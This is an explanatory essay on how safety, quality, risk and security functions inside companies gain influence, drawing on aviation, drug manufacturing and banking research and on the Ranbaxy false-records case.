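# How low-priority safety and compliance functions gain influence inside companies

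## What safety and compliance functions do, and why companies give them low priority

A control function is a group inside a company whose job is to limit harm or rule-breaking by the rest of the company. Aircraft makers employ safety engineers, drug manufacturers run quality units, banks have risk departments, and most large firms have an information-security team. These groups work alongside the business line, the staff who design, make or sell the product and whom the company judges on output or revenue. Both depend on the same budget and ultimately on the same chief executive. Safety staff in AI companies now look to the history of these older functions because they also have to persuade colleagues to slow or change a product that the company wants to release.

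### Four ordinary decisions

An aviation safety engineer spends much of the working week analyzing what happens when a part fails. For a sensor that feeds the flight controls, for example, the engineer works out what the aircraft would do if the sensor sent false readings, assigns that outcome a severity class, and checks whether the design makes it rare enough. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the classes for large aircraft, most recently in *System Safety Assessments* (2024).

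| Class | Typical effect | How rare it must be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major | Much heavier crew workload; distress or injuries among passengers | Remote: unlikely to happen to any given aircraft, but may happen several times across a number of them |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote: may happen a few times over the life of all aircraft of that type |
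| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: should never happen over the life of all aircraft of that type, and no single failure may cause it |

The engineer's rating of the false reading can greatly affect the company's costs. The original design may pass if the engineer rates the reading major, but if the rating is catastrophic, one sensor cannot be enough and the company has to pay for a backup, along with its wiring, software and testing.

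In a drug factory, the quality unit must approve or reject materials and finished batches. Its typical decision is whether to release a batch. Suppose a reviewer in the unit sees from the record that a drying step ran hotter than the procedure allows. The reviewer asks production what happened and holds the batch until someone has investigated properly. The tablets may well be fine, but the company can't sell them in the meantime.

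A bank's risk officer enforces limits on what traders may lose. Banks often state the limit as value-at-risk, which *Enterprise risk management in action* (Mikes, 2005) describes as the loss a bank would suffer in dire but not extreme conditions. For example, a one-day value-at-risk of $10 million at 99% confidence means losses should exceed $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. If a desk's figure climbs to $12 million against a limit of $10 million, the trader will probably argue that the position is about to make money, but the officer still tells the trader to cut it or takes the case to someone who can grant an exception.

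The security reviewer's case is often less clear. For example, a software team wants to ship on Thursday, and the reviewer finds that one internal service accepts requests without checking who sent them. An attacker could exploit the flaw only after getting inside the company's network. The reviewer can insist on a fix that takes two weeks or let the release go ahead on a promise to fix the flaw later, and often has no agreed numerical standard for choosing between them.

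### Where the functions came from, and which have law behind them

Safety engineering is the oldest of these occupations. *Professions, power and paradox in occupational safety and health* (Walters, 2024) traces workplace safety, a separate field from aviation safety, to industrial firms of the early twentieth century. American practitioners founded a society in 1911, although fewer than a fifth of its members were qualified engineers. By mid-century, advocates were appealing to employers' interests by presenting safety as "loss prevention". In aviation, the FAA established its system safety criteria in 1970. The manufacturer that applies for certification has the legal duty to meet them, and the engineer's standing comes from that duty. Some Boeing employees, called "unit members", have more direct power because they approve items on the FAA's behalf, according to The Air Current.

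Quality units have the clearest legal basis. US manufacturing rules dating from 1978 require drug makers to have one and give it "authority to approve or reject" products (eCFR, *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, 2026).

Bank risk management is much younger. Mikes dates its rise as a financial discipline to the mid-1990s, after the collapse of Barings Bank and several other billion-dollar losses. International regulators then wrote the new measurement techniques into the rules on how much capital a bank must hold, so banks had to measure their risks. Those rules are less help to a risk officer arguing with a trader over a single position. Information security has the weakest backing of the four functions. In most industries, a security team can hold up a release only if company policy gives it that right.

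The law can also back a task without protecting the person who does it. Walters compares safety staff with company doctors. Both draw a salary from the firm they advise, but the law often entitles doctors to professional independence, and Walters finds little sign that general safety practitioners have won a similar right.

### The three lines

Companies commonly describe how they divide the work of managing risk as "three lines", a model that the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, revised in 2020. In the IIA's version, the first line is the managers and staff who provide the product and manage the risks that come with it. The second line advises on those risks, monitors them and challenges how the first line manages them. Its subjects include legal compliance, information security and quality assurance. The third line, internal audit, gives an independent opinion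 on how well the company governs itself and manages risk. It answers to the board, which hires and fires its head.

The IIA leaves responsibility for managing risk with the first line, so a safety engineer who objects to a design does not take over the decision. It also treats the second line as part of management and concludes that second-line roles are "never fully independent" of it, whatever their reporting line (the person or committee that a function answers to and that sets its budget, pay and appointments). Internal audit stays independent by keeping out of management's decisions, but a control function has to take part in them to change a design or stop a trade.

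The boundaries are less clear in practice. The IIA issued another revision in July 2026, aimed mainly at the board according to its *Statements of Position* (2026). Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, objects that the second line now covers almost anyone with specialist advice to give. An information-security team designs and operates its own controls and challenges other people's, which puts it in both lines. Marks credits the new text with dropping the idea that the second line "oversees" the first, though the IIA's 2020 document already described support and challenge in nearly the same words. His complaint about blurred lines is better founded, because a security team that runs the login system has deadlines and outages of its own, which may affect how hard it presses other teams about theirs.

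### Formal and relational authority

Second-line staff usually have some formal authority, the right to give instructions, which may come from law, contract or company rules. Relational authority is the ability to get people to follow those instructions willingly, which staff earn through their dealings with them. The distinction comes from *To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015), a study of two groups of compliance specialists at an American university. Both groups oversaw the same 71 laboratories and had similar responsibilities and resources. Researchers repeatedly complained to managers about one group's instructions but never about the other's.

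Huising explains why the right to give orders is often not enough to get people to comply. Patients choose their doctor, want the cure and can go elsewhere, whereas researchers are assigned a biosafety officer, and neither side can dismiss the other. The officer's advice solves a problem for the university or the state, and following it often takes the researcher's own time. A doctor loses nothing when a patient ignores advice, because the patient comes back needing more treatment. The officer, by contrast, depends on researchers' compliance. When researchers ignore the officer, the officer looks ineffective to the managers above them both, who may step in and change how the officer works.

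The same conditions hold for a trader and a risk officer, or for a programmer and a security reviewer. Control functions also rely on the business line for information. A risk officer who can stop a trade but has no goodwill on the trading floor may hear about the trade late, or hear the most favorable account of it.

### Why managers rank these functions below output

Companies give safety and compliance functions low priority mainly because of incentives. The drawbacks are immediate and visible, such as delayed launches, added salaries and lost customers, while the benefit is hard to see because it is the absence of an accident.

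Suppose a safety programme costs $1 million a year and removes a 2% yearly chance of a $100 million accident. It prevents an average of $2 million a year in losses, twice its cost. If a manager cancels it and stays in the job for three years, the chance of no accident in that time is 0.98³, or about 94%, and the manager has $3 million of savings to report. A manager paid on output or profit can therefore expect to gain from cancelling the programme, even though the company loses on average.

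*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes a related pattern in programmes to improve manufacturing and product development. Most of these programmes failed to produce significant results, largely because of how they interacted with the economic, social and psychological structures around them, and the technique used had little to do with it. This evidence is indirect, since improvement programmes are not control functions, but the two compete for the same staff time.

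Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management—the Revealing Hand*, describe how NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory hired the engineer Gentry Lee to build a new risk process after two Mars spacecraft failed in 1999. Lee believed the laboratory would never have granted the authority or the money without a run of catastrophic failures. Many managers at NASA and elsewhere thought of risk management as the "business prevention department". Incentives were part of the problem, but Lee saw overconfidence as the main one. Lee's colleagues had graduated at the top of their classes and were used to being right.

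Competition can also lead chief executives to give risk management low priority. Kaplan and Mikes write that before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, the chief executives of Merrill Lynch and Citigroup pushed their firms to take more risk to keep up with competitors' trading profits. A risk officer who challenges a trader in such a firm is also challenging the chief executive's strategy.

Control staff also face pressure through their own pay. Boeing had reorganised the unit whose members approve items for the FAA, in order to shield them from interference and retaliation. In 2024, after more than 250 interviews, an expert panel reported on the company's safety culture. According to Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing's Safety Culture* (2024), the panel found that management could still control those members' salaries. The panel also told the FAA that some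 of the unit's members doubted the company's reporting systems would protect people who spoke up.

### The case against control functions

Giving these functions low priority is sometimes reasonable, because a clean safety record is weak evidence that a programme works. Ten years without an accident are certain if the $1 million programme works perfectly, but still about 82% likely if it does nothing. An executive can therefore fairly ask what the money buys.

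Control staff also have incentives to be more cautious than the risk warrants and to produce paperwork. Reviewers will have to explain their decision if a product they approved later hurts someone. They seldom have to explain blocking a good product, because nobody can identify the customers it would have helped. Walters describes safety staff who help run complex bureaucratic systems that exist to protect their employer from litigation, which may do little for anyone on the shop floor.

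Diligent safety staff can also miss the danger. Before the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's failures in 1999, its risk assurance staff concentrated on quality checklists. Some engineers were using English units while others used metric, and the laboratory lost the Mars Climate Orbiter as a result. At a retail bank that Kaplan and Mikes call Saxon Bank, the chief risk officer recalled inheriting a department "so independent as to be totally irrelevant". Its staff wrote criticisms of the business after the losses had happened.

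The economist Albert Hirschman went further and argued that ignorance of risk can be useful. He thought people underestimate both the difficulties of a bold project and their own ability to solve them, so a planner who foresaw every difficulty would reject projects that would have succeeded. Kaplan and Mikes answer that Hirschman was studying timid public officials, whereas NASA's engineers were overconfident, and that good risk management lets an organisation attempt riskier projects. Their reply fits the NASA laboratory well, but they concede that academic studies have not yet confirmed whether or how risk management adds value to firms in general.

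### A record made mostly of disasters

The question stays open partly because most evidence about control functions comes from case studies, many of which begin with a disaster. After a crash or a bank collapse, investigators with legal powers read the emails and question the staff. When a risk officer talks a manager out of a bad deal, there is nothing to investigate and often no record. Kaplan and Mikes point out that surveys count risk departments, committees and tools, but do not measure how often risk staff stopped a dangerous project.

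Working backwards from disasters also cannot show how useful a typical warning is. Investigators typically find at least one manager who had information that could have prevented the disaster, but they do not count the similar warnings that other managers ignored without consequence. Disaster cases are therefore much better evidence of how a warning was missed than of how often managers should act on warnings.

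Studies of successful functions are also biased. Kaplan and Mikes looked for organisations whose risk systems had lasted at least five years and had active support from top management. Their cases show how a risk function works once it has that support, but exclude functions that never got it.

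## Working out how much influence a function has

A new head of safety or security should find out how much influence the function already has before trying to gain more. The organisation chart is a poor guide. Two British banks gave their risk functions equal formal standing, but one function ended up influential and the other weak. Asking the function's own staff isn't much better, because they remember the arguments they took part in but may never have heard about decisions managers made without them.

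Sociologists have asked why some departments get their way more often than others. Finance researchers have looked for signs of a risk department's power in banks' published documents, then checked whether banks with more powerful risk departments had smaller losses.

### Why some departments have more say than others

Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, compared the power of departments, whereas earlier writing on power in organizations had concentrated on bosses and subordinates. They argued that a department's power comes from the division of labor, because each department does part of the work and needs others to do the rest. On their theory, a department gains power when it copes with uncertainty that other departments face, when nobody else could easily do its job, and when its work is central to theirs. Together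 these give it control over "strategic contingencies", the things other departments need to carry on.

The idea that power goes to those who can control areas of uncertainty came from the French sociologist Michel Crozier. Hickson recalled in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* that he found it in a textbook footnote about Crozier's forthcoming book. In the later theory, a department gains power by coping with uncertainty, not just by facing it or warning people about it. A safety team that reports a danger but leaves the engineers to work out what to do has added to their uncertainty.

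A bank's trading desk knows its own positions but often not those of other desks, so it can't tell whether the bank as a whole has bet too heavily on house prices, and senior managers may not know either. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in 2008 that managers at some firms had missed part of their exposure to subprime mortgages because the firms held it indirectly, for example through off-balance-sheet vehicles. A risk team that adds up these exposures fast enough for people to act on them is coping with a real uncertainty. The team may not be hard to replace, though. Regulators insist that a bank measure its risks, but the bank can hire different people to do it or buy the calculations from a supplier. How central the team is depends on its tasks. It is more central if traders need its agreement to raise a limit the same afternoon than if it only produces a monthly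 report, which trading can continue without.

It makes sense to apply the three conditions to each task separately, because a team may score very differently on two of its own tasks. Suppose a security team runs the company's login system and also reviews new software. When the login system fails, everybody stops work within minutes, and few people outside the team can repair it. But if programmers can release software without a review, nobody has to wait for one. The team could then have a great deal of power over logins and almost none over software releases.

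The theory's assumption that other departments want the uncertainty dealt with fits control functions less well. A trader, like the researchers in Huising's study, may have little personal use for a control function's help. The function can therefore do difficult and valuable work for the company without the business line feeling dependent on it.

Hickson's team tested the theory in small breweries and then in packaging factories, which they chose because each had the same easily understood set of departments. They collected data by several methods and, by Hickson's account, got clear results. *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power* (Saunders, 1990) reports a less favorable test, which used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities to compare the original theory with a modified one. In the original, the three conditions give a department control over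 what others need, and that control gives it power. In the modified version, control affects how much power each condition gives, so a department could be very hard to replace and still be weak if nothing important depended on it. Saunders found partial support for the modified version.

Breweries, packaging factories and universities are quite different from a bank's risk department, and 54 administrators is a small sample. The theory is useful as a list of questions to ask about a function, but the evidence isn't strong enough to turn the answers into a score.

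### Measuring power from public documents

An outsider can't easily see who copes with what inside a bank, but can often see who is an executive and what the best-paid people earn. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, collected this information by hand from the annual filings of 74 large US bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. They combined it into a Risk Management Index with five parts:

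- whether the chief risk officer (CRO) is an executive officer
- whether the CRO is among the five best-paid executives
- the CRO's pay as a share of the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee includes at least one outside director with banking experience
- whether that committee meets more often than the average for all the banks

They left whether a bank had a CRO out of the main index, because a bank could have one without reporting it, and included it only in an alternative version. They combined the parts using principal component analysis, which chooses the weights so that the combined score captures as much of the variation among the banks as possible. The researchers therefore didn't have to pick the weights themselves. However, a part gets a heavy weight because it tends to rise and fall with the other parts, and it might still do little to prevent losses.

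Most of the pay figures are estimates. Public companies have to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, and the CRO was among them in just 19.5% of the observations (each covering one bank in one year). Ellul and Yerramilli estimated the rest. If a bank had a lower-paid CRO, they took the fifth-best-paid executive's pay as a percentage of the chief executive's and subtracted one percentage point. If it reported no CRO, they used the chief financial officer's pay where they could. They argue that overstating CROs' pay should make it harder to find a link with risk, and their results got stronger when they entered zero for banks without a CRO. But their average of 32% of the chief executive's pay is not a reliable measure of what CROs typically earned.

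The outcome they cared most about was "tail risk", the size of a bank's losses on very bad days. In the 2010 paper this is the average fall in the bank's share price on the worst 5% of days for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They then estimated an equation of this form for 2000 to 2008:

tail risk this year = a + b × (index last year) + controls + bank effect + year effect

The controls include the bank's size, profitability and bad loans. The bank effect accounts for anything about a bank that stays the same throughout, such as a long tradition of caution, and the year effect accounts for anything that affects all banks at once, such as a crash. Therefore b measures how a bank's tail risk tends to change after its index rises relative to other banks' in the same period.

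Ellul and Yerramilli found that a score one standard deviation higher on the index was associated with tail risk 0.62 standard deviations lower. This is a very large effect, equivalent to cutting 1.5 percentage points from an average bad-day loss of 2.5%. But the result is fragile, because it lost statistical significance once they controlled for how the chief executive's pay depended on the share price and its volatility (p = 0.19). If there were no real relationship, a link at least that strong would still appear by chance about one time in five. The alternative index, which counts whether a CRO exists, remained statistically significant with this control.

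*The Journal of Finance* published a much revised version in 2013. The manuscript of that version, Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012), uses more years of data and reports a much smaller effect.

| | 2010 working paper | 2012 manuscript |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample | 74 banks, 2000–2008 | 72 banks, 1995–2010 |
| Existence of a CRO | Only in an alternative index | In the main index |
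| CRO's pay | All pay | Leaves out stock and option awards |
| Bad days | The S&P 500's worst 5% | The bank's own worst 5% |
| Fall in tail risk for one standard deviation more on the index | 0.62 standard deviations | About 0.08 to 0.19 standard deviations |

The manuscript gives the effect as 5.4% to 13.2% of average tail risk, and the standard deviations in the table are calculated from its summary figures. A bank that typically lost 4.7% on its worst days would instead lose 4.1% to 4.4%. The upper estimate comes from comparing each bank with itself over time, as the 2010 result does, so the like-for-like comparison is 0.62 standard deviations in the 2010 result against 0.19 in the manuscript. The smaller effect is still worth having, but quoting only the 2010 figure overstates it by a factor of about three.

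The index is also only a rough guide to any single bank. The average score just before the financial crisis was about 0.67. JPMorgan Chase scored 1.18 and Wells Fargo 1.27, while Citigroup, whose chief executive was pushing for more risk, scored 0.48. But Wachovia scored 0.83, which was above average, and had to sell itself to Wells Fargo in 2008. Across the sample, the simple correlation between the index and tail risk was close to zero (−0.03). The link appears only after allowing for other differences, partly because the biggest banks tended to have both stronger risk functions and larger losses on bad days.

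The evidence is mixed on whether an observer could collect one part of the index and ignore the rest. In the 2010 paper, the CRO's relative pay seemed to matter more for tail risk than the quality of the board committee. In the 2012 manuscript, neither had a significant link with tail risk on its own when each bank was compared with itself over time.

### Risk managers' pay and mortgage defaults

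Another study used pay to predict loan defaults, an outcome closer to a risk manager's daily work. *Financial regulation and securitization* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) looked at subprime mortgages that lenders made to sell to investors. Lenders have less reason to check whether a borrower can repay if they won't be holding the loan. According to Ellul and Yerramilli, the study measured a risk manager's power by that person's share of the total pay of the five best-paid executives, and found lower default rates at lenders where the share was higher. Keys and colleagues concluded that stronger risk departments partly offset the temptation to lend carelessly.

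There is good evidence that this temptation existed. Investors treated a credit score of 620 as a cut-off, and Keys and Piskorski report that lenders sold on nearly twice as many poorly documented loans just above the cut-off as just below it. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are nearly the same, so comparing their loans shows how lenders behaved when a loan was easier to sell. Differences in how much lenders paid their risk managers were not accidental in this way. A lender might pay its risk manager more and also turn down more bad borrowers because it was already careful.

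High pay can also be a misleading sign of independence. According to *WARNING* (2010), a paper on finance and the limits of its mathematical models, most CROs, like other senior managers, receive stock options and annual bonuses that depend partly on company profits. A CRO paid this way may lose money by stopping a profitable trade. This is why Ellul and Yerramilli took stock and option awards out of their pay measure when they revised their paper. An observer inside a company should ask what the bonus depends on as well as how big it is.

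### Do strong controls lower risk, or do cautious banks choose both?

All of these results could arise because cautious banks choose both a powerful risk function and low risk. If so, giving a reckless bank a powerful CRO would change nothing. The results could also understate the benefit of a strong risk function, because a bank that plans to take big risks may build one to manage them.

Ellul and Yerramilli take the objection seriously, and one of their own tests supports it. After the Russian financial crisis of 1998, the banks it hit hardest strengthened their risk functions no faster than other banks did, and their scores remained lower through 2009. If banks learned from losses, these banks should have improved the most. The result is what one would expect if each bank has a fairly fixed attitude to risk that shapes its controls.

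The bank effect in the equation accounts for attitudes that never change, but not for a bank that becomes more cautious and then tightens its controls and cuts its risks at the same time. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli used an "instrument", something that changes a bank's controls without affecting its risk in any other way. Their instrument was how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. The link between controls and tail risk remained, but was significant only at the 10% level. The method assumes that the behavior of similar banks affects a bank's later risk only through its controls. This is its weak point, because banks of similar size often share competitors and supervisors, and pressure from either could change a bank's appetite for risk directly.

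They also tried a model that allows past risk to influence current controls. Its estimated effect was more than four times as large as the biggest estimate from their ordinary equations, which is a reason to trust it less. The standard check on the model's instruments gave a p-value of 1.000, and a value that high often means the model has too many instruments for the check to detect a problem.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a cleaner test. It required publicly traded US bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer (CRO) as well. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, studied 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They first compared banks that had to add a committee or a CRO with banks that already had one, then compared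 banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it.

Neither the committee nor the CRO reduced risk. The first comparison gave weak evidence that adding a CRO increased it, although the second did not. Risk fell markedly across the banks after the law passed, so anyone who looked at only one bank before and after it hired a CRO would probably have credited the CRO with a general trend.

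These findings seem to contradict Ellul and Yerramilli's, but the two studies measured different things. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether having a CRO matters, and counted only executives with "risk" in their title. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how senior and well paid the risk chief was, and accepted a chief credit officer or chief lending officer with a company-wide remit. By their count, every bank in the sample had a CRO by 2008. A bank that creates the post only to comply with the law can give the job to someone junior whom nobody consults. So both studies could be right, if powerful risk functions reduce losses and compulsory ones do little. The experiment can't confirm that powerful ones reduce losses, because the law required banks to create the post but couldn't make them listen to whoever held it.

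Other research suggests that having a CRO means little on its own. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite work by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a CRO. They attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite Hines and Peters, who concluded that the risk committees financial institutions set up voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 were largely symbolic.

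Having a CRO or a risk committee is therefore very weak evidence that a function has influence, and rank and pay are only moderate evidence. Direct evidence about decisions is probably more useful than any of these. The bank studies don't have it, but people inside a company can often compile it.

### A worked assessment

Suppose a payments company has a security team that reviews new products, and the company made 80 launches last year. All figures in this example are invented. The observer should take the number of launches from the company's release log, since the security team can't list launches it never heard about.

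| Measure | Figures | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security chief's salary and cash bonus as a share of the chief executive's | $240,000 of $1.2 million | 20% |
| Launches the team saw before the decision to go ahead | 52 of 80 | 65% |
| The team's objections that changed the outcome | 12 of 20 | 60% |

An objection counts as changing the outcome if the company fixed the flaw before launch, delayed the launch or dropped a feature. A promise to fix the flaw later doesn't count until somebody has fixed it.

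The pay ratio is hard to interpret without knowing other salaries in the same company. If the heads of engineering and sales each earn $600,000, the security chief probably ranks well below the people whose launches the team reviews. The other two results look respectable, since the team sees about two-thirds of launches and wins more than half of its arguments. Overall, it changed 12 of the 80 launches, or 15%.

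The team looks less influential when the launches are sorted by size, because it saw only four of the ten largest beforehand. Sorting its objections by the length of delay they asked for has a similar effect. The team won ten of the eleven that asked for less than a week and two of the nine that asked for more. So the company mostly listens to its security team when the delay is short, and those short delays account for ten of the twelve wins behind the 60% figure.

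Staff also learn which arguments they will lose and stop making them, which raises the success rate while the team's influence falls. The observer can ask team members, in private, which concerns they kept to themselves. If they recall ten, and the observer counts these as lost, the success rate drops to 12 out of 30, or 40%. The success rate can also understate the team's influence, because programmers who respect the team may fix flaws they know it would object to before the review, and those changes never appear as objections. The observer can also ask a few programmers what they changed in advance, although their answers will be harder to count.

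The numbers are too small for fine comparisons. Twelve successes in 20 is compatible with an underlying success rate from about 36% to 81%, so a fall to ten in 20 the following year would, by itself, be almost no evidence that the team had lost influence. A high rate also doesn't show that the objections were right. A team that blocks good products for bad reasons has plenty of influence, and the observer would need to look at individual cases to judge whether the team was using its influence well.

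Even so, the figures suggest that the security chief should first find out how six of the company's largest launches went ahead without the team last year. In Hickson's terms, the team deals with uncertainty well enough for programmers to accept its smaller requests, but it isn't central, because most of the largest launches can go ahead without it. Becoming more persuasive wouldn't help in meetings the team doesn't attend, so that work should come later.

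## Controlling an approval the business needs

A control function that keeps being left out of the largest launches can try to get control of an approval step, where work cannot proceed until the function agrees. The business line then has to come to the function, which no longer depends on being invited. In Hickson's theory, the step makes the function central whether or not other departments value its work.

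Pharmaceutical quality units have unusually strong approval power, because a US drug maker breaks the law if it sells a batch that its quality unit hasn't approved.

### What the US rule gives a quality unit

The rule, 21 CFR 211.22 in eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals*, extends the quality unit's authority to containers, labels, half-finished material and products that another company makes under contract. The unit's authority also covers any procedure or specification that affects the drug's identity, strength, quality or purity, so it has a say before production starts. The company has to give the unit access to adequate laboratories and put its responsibilities in writing.

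The rule has force because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can block drugs from a company that ignores it. According to the United States' *Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2012) against the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy, the law treats a drug as "adulterated" if the company made it in breach of the manufacturing rules. The government does not have to show that anything is wrong with the drug itself. A sales director who ships good tablets without the unit's approval has therefore shipped adulterated drugs, which the FDA can stop at the border.

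Section 211.22 doesn't specify who appoints the head of the quality control unit, how long the unit may take to decide, or who, if anyone, may overrule it.

### A batch from production record to release

The ingredients for the tablets whose drying step ran too hot had arrived at the factory weeks earlier and gone into quarantine, where each lot had to stay until the quality unit released it. Production staff then followed a batch record, a copy of a master document that one person had written, a second had checked, and both had signed. As they worked, they filled in the dates, equipment, weights, test results, and the names of those who carried out and checked each significant step. If one person added an ingredient by hand, another had to verify it.

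The finished tablets went back into quarantine while the laboratory tested the identity and strength of the active ingredient and the quality unit read the production record. Suppose the procedure allows the dryer to reach 60°C, and the record shows 68°C for forty minutes. The company then has to investigate that batch and any others that may have the same problem, even those already in pharmacies. A faulty thermostat could therefore hold up a month's production.

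If the investigation finds that the thermostat was misreading and the tablets never overheated, the unit can release them. If the tablets fail a specification, the unit must reject them. The company may reprocess them only with the unit's approval, and the reprocessed tablets have to meet the same standards.

The unit therefore has less discretion than "approve or reject" suggests. When a test result is clearly bad, the regulations determine the decision, and when everything is in order, the unit has little to decide. Its judgment matters most when someone in production explains a discrepancy and the unit has to decide whether to believe the explanation. A production manager with a late shipment will probably also apply the most pressure in these cases.

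### The European Qualified Person

The European Union gives the decision to a named individual, the Qualified Person (QP), who certifies each batch before release. According to GMP Publishing's *What are the responsibilities of the Qualified Person*, the QP must ensure that the company made and checked the batch in line with national law, the product's marketing authorisation and good manufacturing practice. The current guidance is the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), which took effect in April 2016.

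Nobody could personally check everything that goes into a batch, and the guidance doesn't require it. According to *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*, the QP must perform a few duties in person but can delegate the work behind 21 others, relying on the company's quality systems. The QP must still have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". For example, a QP who relies on a laboratory's results needs a regular way to find out whether the laboratory is competent.

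Naming an individual makes it harder to spread the blame. In a unit, an analyst can say that the tests passed, a reviewer can say that the record was complete, and the head can say that both of them had signed. A QP can't shift responsibility this way, and so has a strong personal reason to refuse a doubtful batch. But a company can pressure one person more easily than a department, and it usually pays that person's salary, as Boeing does for the employees who approve designs for the FAA. A company could also combine the two arrangements by having a quality unit do the checking and one of its members sign. The rules alone are not evidence of which arrangement stops more bad batches.

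### Designing an approval step

When a company sets up an approval step, probably its most important choice is what happens if nobody decides. Under the drug rules, a batch of tablets stays in quarantine until someone approves it. Many companies would find it more natural to let a change go ahead unless a reviewer objects within a set time, such as five days, but then changes go through unread when the reviewer is overworked. The default also determines whether the product manager or the reviewer has to chase the other. A manager who can't proceed without approval has a reason to send complete records and even to argue for more reviewers, while one who only has to wait out a deadline does best by sending the records late.

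Requiring approval before release can cause serious problems, so the drug regulations make an exception for some radioactive drugs that decay so quickly they would be useless by the time a sterility test finished. Companies may release these drugs before the result arrives, as long as they complete the test as soon as possible.

Reviewers are sometimes wrong, so someone also has to be able to overrule them, at least where no law forbids it. If the manager of the delayed product can do so, the function's decision is only advice. It is better to reserve the power for an executive senior to both sides, who has to give the decision and the reasons in writing. This makes overruling slightly embarrassing, so executives will probably do it only when they think they could defend it later.

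A time limit on reviews protects the business line from open-ended delay, and it gives reviewers who meet the deadline a good answer to accusations of obstruction. The limit works better if the clock starts only when the evidence is complete and if overdue cases go to a more senior person. Approving them automatically would make approval the default again.

The remaining choices are which cases get a full review and what evidence a team has to supply. The drug regulations offer a useful compromise on evidence. A manufacturer may accept a supplier's test results for an ingredient, but it has to run at least one identity test itself and periodically check that the supplier's results are reliable. A security team could similarly accept most of a software team's own test results and repeat a few of the tests.

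### Reviewing everything or only the riskiest tenth

Suppose a software company makes 200 product changes a year, and its security team has to approve each one. All the figures are invented. A full review takes three staff days. A quick screen, in which a reviewer scores the change against a list of risk factors, takes a quarter of a day. Each reviewer works 220 days a year.

The company could fully review every change, or it could screen every change and fully review only the roughly one in ten that score above a threshold. The table compares the two policies, and shows full review with three reviewers and with four.

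| | Full review of all 200, three reviewers | Full review of all 200, four reviewers | Screen of all 200, full review of 20, one reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work in a year | 600 staff days | 600 staff days | 110 staff days |
| Average delay to a change | 7.6 working days | 3.5 working days | 1.3 days for most, 4.3 for the riskiest 20 |
| Delay summed over all changes | About 1,530 days | About 700 days | About 310 days |

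The delays include time spent waiting for a free reviewer. They are calculated with standard queueing formulas, which assume that changes arrive at random and reviewers take them in order. Three reviewers have 660 days for 600 days of work, so they are busy 91% of the time. A queue therefore forms whenever several changes arrive together, and the average change spends longer in the queue than in review. Adding a fourth reviewer cuts the total delay by more than half. When product managers complain that security is slow, the cause may be that the team has too little spare capacity.

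Selective review takes far less staff time, but it will miss more flaws. Suppose ten of the 200 changes contain a serious flaw, and a full review finds a flaw 80% of the time. Reviewing everything would find eight flaws. If the screen sends six of the ten flawed changes to full review, selective review would find about five. Reviewing everything would therefore take another 490 staff days to find about three more flaws, or roughly 150 days per additional flaw, compared with 23 days per flaw under selective review. The extra time is well spent if a typical flaw could expose every customer's bank details, but not if it would take a week to clean up. Drug regulators require a review of every batch, which makes sense because patients usually can't tell a bad tablet from a good one.

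The result depends on how well the screen works. If it were no better than chance, only about one flawed change would reach full review. The team could check the screen by fully reviewing ten of the 180 low-scoring changes each year, picked at random, which would take 30 staff days. But this sample has only about a 17% chance of finding a flaw if the screen works as described, and 34% if the screen is useless, so a clean sample after one year is almost no evidence that the screen works. The sample is more useful as a deterrent, because anyone who describes a risky change as minor can't be sure of escaping a full review. The business line also shouldn't score its own changes, since it gains from low scores.

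### Ranbaxy's false records

Ranbaxy Laboratories was India's largest maker of generic drugs when the US government sued it in 2012. Its factories had quality staff, written procedures, and forms with a box for a second signature. These were of little use because many of the records were false.

In March 2008, FDA investigators visited Ranbaxy's Batamandi plant and compared its manufacturing paperwork with the guards' gate log. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2008) describes 14 cases in which people had signed to confirm that equipment was cleaned although, according to the gate log, they weren't there. Some had signed in the boxes for production's check or quality assurance's clearance. Ranbaxy replied that one employee hadn't realised that checking a task meant being present, and had asked a colleague to bring the records to him at a neighbouring plant. The company also objected that the gate log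 was never meant to be accurate, but it relied on the same log to show that another employee had been present on other days.

FDA asked why the quality unit hadn't noticed. The most likely reason is that it reviewed the batch records, which had signatures in the right boxes. A reviewer who reads only the records usually can't tell when a signature is false.

Problems with stability testing were known by then. A drug maker sets an expiry date by storing samples under controlled conditions and testing them at intervals, for example after three, six and nine months. In 2006, FDA found hundreds of Ranbaxy's samples in refrigerators, where many drugs break down more slowly than on a pharmacy shelf. FDA (2009) also reported that many of the tests supposedly done months apart were done on the same day or within a few days of each other. When Ranbaxy and a consultant audited 171 test reports on the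 refrigerated samples, they had to correct the test dates in all of them and found 122 instances of results copied wrongly from the raw data.

The audit found that all the samples behind those reports had met their specifications, so false records did not always mean bad drugs. But sometimes they hid a failure, as with one product whose original report showed a pass on an impurity test when the corrected figures showed too much of the impurity.

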